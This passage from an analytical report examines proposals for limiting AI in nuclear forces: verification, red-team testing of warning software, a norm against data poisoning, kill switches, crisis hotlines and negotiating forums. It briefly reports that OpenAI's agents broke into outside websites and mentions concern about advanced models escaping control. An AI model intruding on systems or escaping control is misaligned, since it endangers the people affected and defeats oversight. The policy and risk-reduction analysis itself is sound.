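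Su and colleagues also want states to ensure that drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before attacking, are never used against nuclear infrastructure. Russia might welcome this, but Ukraine would not, because the rule would protect the nuclear-capable Russian bombers that have been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. States would be more likely to accept a rule that protected only early-warning radars and satellites, since blinding a nuclear-armed opponent also endangers the attacker.

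### Export controls

Su and colleagues also mention export controls, such as a Chinese ban on exporting civilian uncrewed vehicles for military purposes. They date the ban to 2025, but cite a July 2024 *Global Times* article about drones.

Export controls work best on things that customs officers can find. International groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group already restrict some hardware and software relevant to AI, but the March paper warns that AI is partly intangible and that both AI and nuclear technology have civilian uses. It reports that China's armed forces built a tool for intelligence analysis in 2024 by adapting a language model that the US company Meta had made publicly available, so there was no shipment for border inspectors to stop.

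Export controls on chips and specialized sensors could still slow some programmes, but they would do little to restrain countries that make their own. They might also widen the technological gap that makes weaker states fear for their nuclear forces. Export bans therefore cannot replace limits that supplier countries accept on their own activities.

### Checking compliance

Inspectors and satellites may see no sign of software, which is a problem for any rule about it and already weakens the human-control pledge. According to the March paper, it is even harder to establish how much the software influenced a weapon's behaviour, at what stage of a decision, and what the people involved contributed. The paper calls the access needed to verify this in nuclear forces "practically impossible", even between cooperating states.

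Other researchers have looked for limits that inspectors could check without reading secret code. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre consider intrusive inspections as well as limits on a weapon's physical characteristics, its observable behaviour and computing infrastructure. Limits on computing infrastructure suit the largest AI models, which need data centres full of specialized chips. They are much less useful for limiting particular weapons, because a program that classifies radar signals or steers a torpedo can run on modest hardware.

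Physical limits are more promising, and nuclear arms control has used them before. The United States modified its B-1B bombers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russian inspectors could check the changes under New START. The treaty also let inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm an object was not nuclear. The same methods could show whether a large drone was wired for nuclear weapons or had a nuclear warhead on board, without revealing anything about its software.

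Inspectors with only partial access can still detect cheating. If a state declares 100 large drones as conventional but has secretly fitted five of them for nuclear weapons, inspectors who examine ten at random have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Three such visits, each with a fresh random choice, raise the chance to about 80 per cent. This works only if the state cannot swap its drones or remove the equipment before the inspectors arrive. Software is far easier to swap, so finding a permitted program during an inspection is little evidence of what the state will run afterwards.

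The March paper cites the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in 2014, as a possible guide. Its members, 30 countries and the European Union, study how states could build confidence in disarmament without sharing weapon secrets. However, inspectors can count warheads, seal them and measure them from behind a screen, while nobody has an equally good way to confirm that a warning system lacks a particular kind of code.

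### Whether unverified limits can work

Whether governments have kept to arms limits without inspections has depended in large part on whether they still wanted the weapons. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev promised, without a treaty or inspections, to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Both countries removed thousands, although the United States later accused Russia of not completing its withdrawals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

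By that standard, a ban on machines that decide by themselves to launch nuclear weapons has decent prospects. A faulty machine would endanger its owner as much as anyone, and leaders rarely want to give up the power to decide. Secret cheating would also bring less benefit than usual, because an automatic retaliation system can't deter adversaries who don't know it exists. The Soviet Union still kept its Perimeter system secret, perhaps because it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders as well as deter American ones.

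Poseidon would be easier to monitor, because satellites can observe its submarines and the facility that Russia is building for it on the Pacific coast. It would be harder to prohibit, because Moscow clearly wants the weapon. A government that asked Russia to give it up would probably have to offer something in return, such as limits on US missile defences, which Putin cited as the reason for developing his new weapons. That would require a large negotiation, whereas Su and colleagues have an "easily achievable" goal in mind.

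Red lines on the use of AI inside warning and decision-support systems are the least likely limits to work without verification. Governments want the speed that AI offers, outsiders cannot see a breach, and an official and an engineer could disagree in good faith about whether one had occurred. Rules of conduct are more likely to work because the state harmed by a breach can detect it without inspectors, as a navy would if one of its submarines were rammed.

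## Transparency, testing standards and technical safeguards

SIPRI's researchers also propose steps that a government can take to make its own software safer without waiting for a rival to agree. It can disclose where it uses AI in its nuclear forces, test the software more rigorously before installing it, and make sure that staff can work without it. The researchers borrow mostly from existing statements on military AI and from civilian regulation.

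### What existing statements on military AI offer

In the March 2025 paper, SIPRI researchers compared five international statements on military AI and sorted their contents into four categories. The awareness category covers acknowledging risks, setting red lines and encouraging states to talk. The responsibility category covers making people answerable for what a system does and training its operators. Safety measures aim to prevent accidents, and security measures protect systems from attack and keep the technology away from irresponsible states and groups.

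| Statement | Awareness | Responsibility | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's position paper, 2021 | No use of AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | National accountability mechanism | Limits on military use of AI data | Proliferation |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Respect for international law | Humans remain responsible | Data protection and quality | Nothing |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews | Oversight by senior officials | Auditable data; continuous testing | Nothing |
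| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Respect for international law | Human control over nuclear decisions | Data rules; continuous monitoring | Proliferation; hostile attacks |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | Respect for international law | Human control over the use of force | Nothing | Proliferation to non-state groups |

The researchers think many of these measures, perhaps most, are relevant to nuclear forces. Oversight by senior officials and training for the people who approve a system would transfer easily. Awareness of risk among suppliers would too, since some of the many contractors that make nuclear equipment will probably use AI themselves. Red lines based on the laws of war are the hardest to transfer, because the Red Cross doubts that nuclear use could ever be lawful.

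The table has the fewest entries under security. Only the REAIM Blueprint explicitly addresses hostile attacks on AI systems, although a nuclear warning network would face more determined attackers than almost any other system.

For safety, the researchers suggest learning from civilian nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sets standards and experts from one country review another's work. But they warn that the NPT limits such cooperation on weapons, because it forbids the five recognized nuclear weapon states from helping any other state acquire nuclear weapons or control over them. The ban covers help to India, Israel and Pakistan, since the treaty recognizes only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The researchers therefore expect states to audit the data behind nuclear systems internally, or at most with a very close ally, as the United Kingdom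 and the United States could under their 1958 defence agreement.

The treaty probably permits more cooperation than this suggests, since a general method for testing image-recognition software does not help anyone build a bomb. Secrecy is likely to prevent more of this cooperation than the law does.

### National declarations

Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to publish their strategies for bringing AI into their nuclear forces and to commit to using it safely. The UN Security Council could then endorse a declaration to strengthen these commitments.

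SIPRI's proposals do not specify how much detail a government should disclose. A useful declaration might list the functions in which the state uses machine learning and those in which it has ruled it out, name the office that approves new systems, and give the schedule for reviewing them. A government could disclose all this without revealing to an enemy how well its radars work.

France already publishes something similar about its nuclear weapons in general. Its defence code describes the safeguards, including the separation of the people who secure the weapons from those who would carry out an order to use them. The government also reports to parliament on these safeguards, according to the European Leadership Network brief *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025). The United Kingdom has no single document of this kind, and the group that appears to monitor weaknesses in its deterrent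 works largely in secret.

As of late 2026, no nuclear-armed state appears to have published a detailed policy on AI systems in its nuclear forces, a review of the subject, or a standard for testing such systems, though some may have secret ones. In February 2025, the British defence ministry told the House of Lords only that research on the risks of AI "in sensitive applications" was under way.

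The United States has legislated more, but mostly about military AI in general. According to Legis1, the defence act that became law in December 2025 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for all its AI systems, covering threats such as data poisoning. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, an overview of the act's main nuclear provisions, mentions none on AI.

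Congress may go further in the defence authorization act for 2027. In June 2026 a House committee approved a version that would create a Pentagon programme for recording and fixing AI failures and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee.

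Security Council endorsement looks unlikely soon. Four of the five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution, voted against the General Assembly text of December 2025, which urged them to publish policies on human control. They might accept a text they had written themselves, especially one that mentioned the benefits of AI. But that text would contain only what all five already agreed on, so the Council's endorsement would add little beyond prestige.

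Declarations also carry some risk for the states making them. A government that admits its warning system depends on a new model tells an enemy what to attack, and if it boasts about the model, it may frighten a rival into building more missiles. A bland declaration would be the safest to publish, but it would reassure hardly anyone.

### Testing the software

The March paper's most technical proposal concerns testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Roughly, testers run the system, measure how it performs, and check whether it meets its specification (verification) and does the job its users need (validation). States that trust each other would begin by writing national standards for military AI, especially for systems relevant to nuclear decisions. They would also agree on common methods for red teaming, in which a friendly team simulates an attack on the system.

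For missile-warning software, a red team might alter satellite images to hide a launch, or might corrupt part of the training data. It could also give officers a false alarm during an exercise and count how many question it. This last test matters because a model can pass every technical check and still mislead the people who use it.

A standard also needs a threshold for passing. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. This would improve on "human control" as a standard because officials would have to say how much risk they accept. Proving that a system meets the ceiling is much harder than setting one.

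If a system gets through *n* independent tests without a mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. The hypothetical warning system discussed earlier could misjudge at most about 1 harmless event in 10 million if its alarms were to be as likely real as false. To show this, testers would need about 30 million tests without a mistake, which would take 3,000 years at 10,000 real events a year.

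Testers would therefore have to simulate events, and their result would be only as reliable as the simulation. Adding a second system would help only if testers could show that the two don't fail together, and a short test is likely to miss a rare shared failure. A numerical ceiling is still useful, as long as people don't mistake the calculated risk for a measured one.

Outsiders can check little about even the best-documented nuclear command system. Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study of US rules for testing nuclear weapon and command systems, finds that performance data for these systems remain classified. New command systems that use AI would also need to be assessed on measures such as the reliability of their algorithms, and the methods for doing so "remain opaque". The study also warns that the existing methods may make the system look more reliable than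 it would be in war.

### Sharing test results

In the longer term, SIPRI's researchers suggest that states exchange the results of their evaluations and red teaming. They see a possible starting point in AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, whose members already plan to run common algorithms on several military systems. But Australia has no nuclear weapons, so the other two members could not simply extend this work to their nuclear forces.

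Sharing test results is more dangerous than sharing test methods. A report that a model misses missile launches under a certain kind of cloud would help an ally fix its own model, but an enemy could use it to evade detection. Rivals are therefore unlikely to exchange anything important about systems in service.

US and Chinese researchers could start by testing models that anyone can download and publishing what they find. Several armed forces may adapt the same model, as China's did with one of Meta's, and would then inherit some of the same faults. Testing the public version wouldn't reveal either side's military secrets, but neither would learn how the other had modified it.

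### A norm against poisoning data

The March paper also raises the idea of a norm against poisoning "safety-critical" data, along with cooperation to detect such poisoning. Under the norm, intelligence services would agree not to corrupt the data that another state's most sensitive systems rely on.

States have a selfish reason to observe such a norm for missile warning, because a state that corrupts its rival's warning data may cause a false alarm and would be the target of any retaliation. States would be more tempted to corrupt the data of software that searches for their hidden missiles, because they gain if the search fails.

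Camouflage makes it harder to define which deception a norm should prohibit. An army that parks inflatable launchers in a field is feeding false data to its enemy's satellites, and no government would give up the right to do this. A workable norm would have to protect warning data while still allowing ordinary deception, which is difficult when the same satellite supplies both warning data and the images in which decoys are meant to appear.

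A breach would also be hard to trace. Bad data may come from a spy, a broken sensor or a careless contractor, and a model trained on public text can absorb falsehoods without anyone breaking into a network. The researchers suggest that states start by cooperating against a shared enemy, protecting AI systems from terrorists and other non-state groups. This is the least controversial form of cooperation, but it doesn't cover attacks by the states best able to carry them out.

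### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review looks for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Su and colleagues propose that any such review cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. Reviewers could trace every point where software enters the system and ask what would happen if its output were wrong, late or missing.

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. According to Berghofer, an independent commission completed the first between 1990 and 1992, and the US Navy later added coded control devices to its Trident submarine missiles. Congress ordered the second in the defence act for 2022, citing new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. Both review teams had access to secret information but were outside the organizations that run the weapons.

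Su and colleagues date the second review to 2022, but that is when it was ordered. It ended in 2024, according to *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI also says that Congress has been briefed on the results, whereas Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. NTI, a US organization that campaigns for these reviews and worked with Congress on the mandate, is better placed to know. The public has seen neither the findings nor any sign of whether they dealt with AI.

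Fail-safe reviews are the most practical of SIPRI's proposals in this area. A government can conduct one without a partner and without revealing anything to an enemy, and it has a strong interest in accurate results. NTI has held workshops on these reviews with officials and experts from China, France, India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. But a secret review does not reassure anyone abroad, and a government can ignore advice that the public never sees.

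Thirty years between reviews is also too long for software, and a review of AI would have to be repeated whenever a system changed significantly. NTI (2025) reports that its scientific advisers are concerned that rapid commercial innovation could disrupt nuclear security, and that a "human in the loop" may be necessary but not sufficient.

### Permissive action links as a precedent

Su and colleagues suggest that friendly nuclear-armed states could develop common ways to assess AI risks. As a precedent for such cooperation, they cite the development "in the 1980s" of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

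The date is about 20 years too late. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers US nuclear weapons, showed Congress a prototype in the spring of 1961. On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy decided in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* to buy such devices for all US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. Su and colleagues cite a 1987 article, which may explain the mistake.

The early history also makes the locks a weaker example of cooperation between nuclear-armed states, because they were partly a protection against allies. Kennedy's order covered American weapons, many of them on allied bases. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, US officials wanted to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One".

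Sharing the devices with another nuclear-armed state would be more difficult. A government that installed a foreign lock would have to wonder whether the supplier could use it to disable the weapons. It would have even more reason to distrust foreign AI software, which is harder to inspect. But a state can share its methods without sharing equipment, by explaining how it tests its models and letting others build their own tests.

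The precedent is more encouraging about overcoming military resistance. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and they cared more about readiness, but Kennedy ordered the locks anyway. However, the navy did not add coded devices to its Trident missiles until the late 1990s, so even a successful safeguard can take decades to spread.

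### Risk tiers modelled on the EU AI Act

Su and colleagues suggest that national regulators could impose stricter standards on AI systems for nuclear use, even if the rules remained secret. They model this on the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which places heavier duties on providers of riskier systems. The act exempts military systems, so governments would copy its structure rather than apply it.

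They don't describe the tiers. One possible arrangement is this:

| Tier | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Software that can authorize a launch | No use of AI |
| High risk | Attack warning; drafting of strike options | Independent tests, red teaming and a way to work without it |
| Medium risk | Predicting when a missile part will fail | Regular tests and monitoring |
| Low risk | Translating a training manual | Ordinary security rules |

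This would let a government concentrate its scarce specialists on the systems that could contribute to a war. It could also enforce the tests simply by refusing to buy from a contractor that fails them.

Risk tiers cause problems when a system in one tier supplies information to a system in another. For example, if a maintenance program wrongly reports that a radar is working properly, officers may trust a false alarm from that radar, even though the program was classified as medium risk. Regulators would need to classify a system by where its output goes as well as by what it does.

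They would also need independence, because a civilian regulator can fine a company, but a defence ministry that buys, operates and inspects its own warning system has little reason to declare it a failure. A separate inspectorate with access to classified information could help, like the outside teams that carried out the US fail-safe reviews.

### A way to switch it off

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, major technology companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit set in advance. Su and colleagues compare this commitment to a "kill switch" and suggest that a similar shutdown mechanism could prevent unintended or escalatory use of force in the nuclear domain.

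The comparison is loose because a company can take weeks to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, while officers in a missile alert would have minutes to switch off a system they were already using.

The consequences of switching off an AI system depend on what it does. If a language model that drafts options starts to behave strangely, staff can turn it off and write the options themselves. If they turn off the software that filters satellite data, they may face far more information than they can read during a crisis. Warning software also lacks the safe default of a permissive action link, which keeps a weapon locked unless the code is entered. A false alarm could start a war, and a missed warning could leave an attack undetected.

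An enemy might also trigger the switch just before a strike to disable a warning system without damaging any radars. Even the suspicion that this was possible could weaken deterrence or lead a nervous government to give more officers the authority to launch.

A physical switch inside the command post that needed two people and could not be operated remotely would reduce this danger. Staff would also need an older, rule-based program to fall back on and other sensors that kept working. They would have to practise regularly, because people who have relied on a model for years may no longer be able to do the work without it. With those precautions, the idea is sensible for decision-support and warning software, but governments are much less likely to accept a switch that disables the weapons.

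### Using AI to reduce nuclear risk

Su and colleagues also want nuclear-armed states to work together to use AI to reduce nuclear risk, but most of their examples are national. In the United States, AI supports the simulations that help keep old warheads safe and reliable, and it searches large amounts of data for signs of illicit nuclear activity. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, similarly describes opportunities in nuclear safety and predictive maintenance, as long as people keep making the critical decisions.

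Some of the other examples are hard to describe as risk reduction. In India, AI has reportedly helped missiles get around electronic jamming, which makes them more effective and may worry Pakistan. An inspection robot at China's Hongyanhe power station may prevent an accident there but is unrelated to nuclear weapons. The US list includes optimizing designs, which could serve new warheads as well as old ones. Congress recently created a programme to develop new or modified nuclear weapons in five years instead of the usual 10–15, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

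Detecting illicit activity is the most promising area for joint work, because much of the evidence is public. NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a US research group, have shown that machine learning and public information can help detect nuclear proliferation. Researchers in several countries could check such findings without access to secret information. Investigators would still have to confirm each lead, because most unusual trade is unrelated to hidden weapons programmes.

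OpenAI and Microsoft have worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on what the announcement described as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that looks after American warheads, have built a classifier that identifies potentially harmful conversations about nuclear technology. Su and colleagues give no results for either project. Judging the classifier would require knowing how many dangerous conversations it misses and how many harmless ones it flags, since students and engineers often ask about nuclear physics.

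The classifier addresses a different danger from the rest of SIPRI's work. It might stop someone from using a chatbot to help build a weapon, but it would not stop a government from trusting a faulty warning system. Its future is uncertain. In March 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses of AI, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). It is unclear whether the order affected Anthropic's joint work with the agency. Anthropic could keep running the classifier alone, but it would have more difficulty learning which questions are dangerous, because much of that knowledge is secret.

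## Hotlines, risk-reduction talks and where to hold them

Even well-tested software sometimes fails. If it fails near another country's nuclear forces, the government that owns it may have only minutes or hours to explain that nobody ordered an attack. Su and colleagues suggest first adapting existing crisis hotlines to incidents involving AI, and also creating new bilateral lines reserved for such incidents, which they think could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. SIPRI's March 2025 paper lists more measures, including joint data centres, risk-reduction centres for AI incidents, and talks between armed forces on doctrine and rules of engagement.

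In March, SIPRI's researchers listed hotlines among the longer-term measures. By October, Su and colleagues had moved them to the short to medium term. That makes sense, since a hotline needs only two willing governments, and rivals often already have some of the equipment.

### How the 1963 and 2013 links worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter, using a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side typed in its own language and the other translated. Written messages left a record and gave leaders time to think about their replies. Operators sent test messages around the clock so they would notice a fault before they needed the line.

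The line proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Soviet forces in the area could watch what the aircraft did next, so Moscow did not have to rely entirely on Johnson's word.

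Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on the cyber link in June 2013. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious software. Officials could send formal questions and notifications about cyber incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had opened in 1988 to exchange notices about missile tests and treaties. The White House cybersecurity coordinator also got a direct telephone line to a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Most of this used equipment and staff already in place for nuclear purposes, so it is a good model for what Su and colleagues propose.

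It also shows the limits of a hotline. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Moscow confirmed that it had received the message and sent a denial after the vote. The equipment worked, but this was not an accident that both governments wanted to clear up.

### Centres, shared data and talks between armed forces

A risk-reduction centre handles routine messages as well as emergencies. For AI, a government could use one to announce an exercise with many uncrewed vessels, or to say that it had withdrawn a faulty program from service. Staff who exchange such notices every week are more likely to recognize an unusual one.

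Notice of a launch still has to reach the radar operators. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket launched by Norwegian and American scientists for a possible missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the information hadn't reached the operators.

At a joint data centre, officers from rival countries would look at warning data together. Russia and the United States agreed in 2000 to build one in Moscow for missile launches, but disputes over taxes and liability initially delayed it, and it never opened. The idea is still attractive because a second warning system helps most when its errors are independent of the first system's, and a rival's satellites are about as independent as a second source can be. But if the rival is the suspected attacker, its data are of little use. Shared data would be more useful for a launch by a third party,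 such as a North Korean missile test that China and the United States both detected.

Talks between armed forces could settle practical questions before an incident, such as whether a crew may shoot at a drone that comes too close. But they are also among the first things governments cancel when relations worsen. China suspended several military exchanges with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Its defence minister later declined a call from his US counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. China did not agree to resume the exchanges until November 2023.

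India and Pakistan have a similar problem. Their armies have had a hotline for decades, and senior officers used it to arrange the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. But India took two days to publicly acknowledge that it had accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in March 2022, and Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. A new line for AI incidents would make little difference if officials were just as slow to use it. A promise to call within a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, might do more.

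The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that governments test their hotlines regularly and add AI incidents and cyber disruption to their crisis procedures. It also suggests that they review the rules for announcing exercises that involve autonomous systems or weapons that can carry nuclear warheads.

AI also strengthens the old case for written messages. Software can now imitate a leader's voice, which makes a telephone call less convincing. A coded text between known terminals is harder to fake.

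### An illustration: a drone approaches a missile submarine

Suppose Country A uses an uncrewed underwater vessel to map the seabed. Its software misclassifies a faint sound as something to investigate, and the vessel turns towards a submarine carrying Country B's nuclear missiles.

The submarine's crew may be the first to notice. They hear a small motor a few kilometres away but can't tell who owns it or why it is coming. Submarines on patrol avoid transmitting, so Country B's government may know nothing for hours.

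Country A learns that something is wrong when the drone fails to surface for its scheduled radio check. Its officers know the drone's last position and can honestly say that nobody ordered it to change course, but they can't tell why it did until they recover it and read its records.

Their message should contain:

- the drone's last known position, course and speed, and how long its battery will last
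- a statement that it is unarmed and that nobody ordered it to leave its route
- what Country A is doing to recover it, and whether it has recalled other drones with the same software

The message should refer to an area of sea without mentioning a submarine. If Country A wrote that its drone was approaching one of Country B's submarines, it would reveal that it could track the submarine, which might frighten Country B more than the drone did. If Country B urgently demanded the drone's removal, it would confirm that something valuable was nearby, so it would do best to acknowledge every such message in the same neutral words, wherever its submarines were.

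Country B still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the approach is deliberate. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What Country A does | Probability if it was an accident | Probability if it was deliberate | Country B's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an explanation | 90% | 50% | 6% |
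| Sends nothing | 10% | 50% | 36% |
| Brings the drone to the surface and lets Country B inspect it | 80% | 5% | 1% |

The explanation helps only a little, because a government that was hunting the submarine might send the same message as a cover story. In a crisis, Country B might initially put the chance of a hunt at 50 per cent, and the message would lower that only to about 36 per cent. Actions that a hunter would be reluctant to take are far more persuasive. Silence is alarming partly because Country B would expect an innocent owner to use the hotline.

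Country A may also be tempted to say nothing. If the drone has found a missile submarine, Country A's navy has gained valuable intelligence by accident, and some officers will want to keep following the submarine. A hotline works best if governments have agreed beforehand to report a stray drone even when they would rather not.

### The US–Chinese channel of September 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two statements are nearly identical, but the Americans wrote "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese wrote "AI". Both governments said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits.

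Neither defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether it meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the hotline. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was a little more specific on 10 November, saying that each country would be able to notify the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

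Judging by these descriptions, the main concern is that a company's most advanced model will escape control or attack a computer network. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that in November the two sides would probably discuss how to define "major risk", which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. It did not mention nuclear weapons.

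The drone in the illustration would therefore not fit this channel well. Its navigation program is hardly "super intelligence", and the people responsible for the channel are not naval officers. Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first AI dialogue took place within trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. They have useful access to their presidents, but a finance official is probably not the best person to explain what an underwater drone is doing.

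Governments also depend on AI companies for information, and could hardly warn a rival about an escaped model if the company hadn't told them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several agencies share responsibility for oversight. Company reporting matters less for military accidents because the armed forces run the equipment themselves, although an officer may need a supplier's help to understand what went wrong.

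### What had happened by late November

The follow-up exchange had not taken place by 24 November, when Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described it as due that month. In *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, the Taiwanese news site UDN gave the date as the 27th and reported that preparations were again being made through the trade talks. It is not yet clear whether the meeting went ahead as planned.

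Trump and President Xi Jinping had met in the meantime, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That wording would surely cover a nuclear strike, but it would be considerably broader than the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons.

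But this was an American minister's summary in a television interview. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, and doesn't mention military operations. According to the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, Bessent also said the leaders had discussed limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but he presented this as a separate topic. So neither government has published anything that says the incident channel covers nuclear forces.

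The channel is still a useful start. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites this year, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The submarine crew faces the same problem. Officials who learn to report such cases could later report military ones too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar point in the headline of *Before the first AI crisis*, which calls for "a habit of talking".

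China and the United States also have older emergency lines, including one between their leaders and one between their defence ministries. For an incident near nuclear forces, adding a standard AI message to the defence line would probably be better than expanding the trade ministers' channel.

### Who could negotiate wider rules

Rules for more than two countries need a forum. All the existing ones leave out important states or lack the power to bind them.

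| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | The five nuclear weapon states recognized by the NPT | Joint statements and practical arrangements | Stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine; leaves out four nuclear-armed states |
| NPT review conferences | NPT members | Conclusions agreed by consensus | No consensus since 2010; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |
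| REAIM | Governments, companies and experts | Voluntary declarations | States can attend without endorsing anything |
| CEND | Officials from over 40 states, including nuclear-armed states outside the NPT | Frank discussion | Informal and unlikely to reach consensus |
| UN First Committee | All UN members | Draft resolutions, passed by majority vote | Resolutions do not bind the nuclear-armed states that oppose them |
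| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states, including all nine with nuclear weapons | Treaties | Any member can block work; no treaty since 1996 |
| UN expert and working groups | A selection of states, or all UN members | Reports and recommended rules | Usually need consensus |

The Conference on Disarmament is probably the least promising forum, even though it includes all nine nuclear-armed states and exists to negotiate treaties. Su and colleagues suggest that either the Conference or the First Committee could start a study in which states name the AI risks that worry them most. The First Committee is the better choice, since a majority there can request a study even if a few states object. The nuclear-armed states could still decline to contribute, which would make the study much less informative.

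The NPT review process has been no more successful. During preparations for the 2026 Review Conference, some members warned that AI might multiply nuclear risks, but the conference ended in May without consensus and so produced no agreed conclusions on AI. The 2015 and 2022 review conferences also failed to reach consensus.

REAIM has the advantage of being open to companies, which know more than most diplomats about how the software works. But China and the United States took part in its third summit, in Spain in February 2026, without endorsing the declaration.

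CEND has a low profile, but it suits the subject because Indian and Pakistani officials can take part without first settling their countries' status under the NPT. It is unclear whether its working groups still meet, and the initiative depends heavily on US interest.

The US currently has little interest in multilateral rules. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But the US is willing to talk to China directly, so bilateral arrangements have better prospects for now.

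The European Leadership Network suggests using the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Its Vienna Document already requires members to announce large military exercises, and they could extend this requirement to exercises with autonomous systems. The OSCE includes France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none of the Asian nuclear-armed states.

### Why SIPRI's researchers gave up on a new forum

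In March 2025, SIPRI's researchers thought a standalone platform "could be a valuable step forwards" because it might connect separate discussions about military AI, nuclear weapons and technologies such as cyber and space. By October, they thought a dedicated forum was "not realistic".

The change is smaller than these quotations suggest. In the same passage, Su and colleagues describe a sequence in which REAIM and CEND generate ideas, more focused talks follow, perhaps among the P5, and the United Nations eventually sets up its own body. A UN expert group on AI and nuclear weapons would in effect be a dedicated forum. Su and colleagues seem to have given up on starting with such a forum, but they still treat it as a possible later step.

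SIPRI's new sequence is better, because a forum created now would face the same mistrust as the old ones, and governments could spend years arguing over its membership and agenda. The sequence's weakness is that some government has to take ideas from REAIM or CEND to the P5, and SIPRI's researchers don't suggest which one.

The UN's work on cybersecurity shows that a modest body can get results. In 2024, despite the war in Ukraine, a working group open to all UN members launched a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a serious cyber incident. A similar directory for military AI would reveal no secrets, and an officer with an urgent message would at least know whom to call.

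### Informal talks

The March paper recommends informal talks before official ones. Diplomats call official negotiations Track 1 and meetings between non-officials Track 2. In a Track 1.5 dialogue, officials meet with outside experts and usually speak in a personal capacity.

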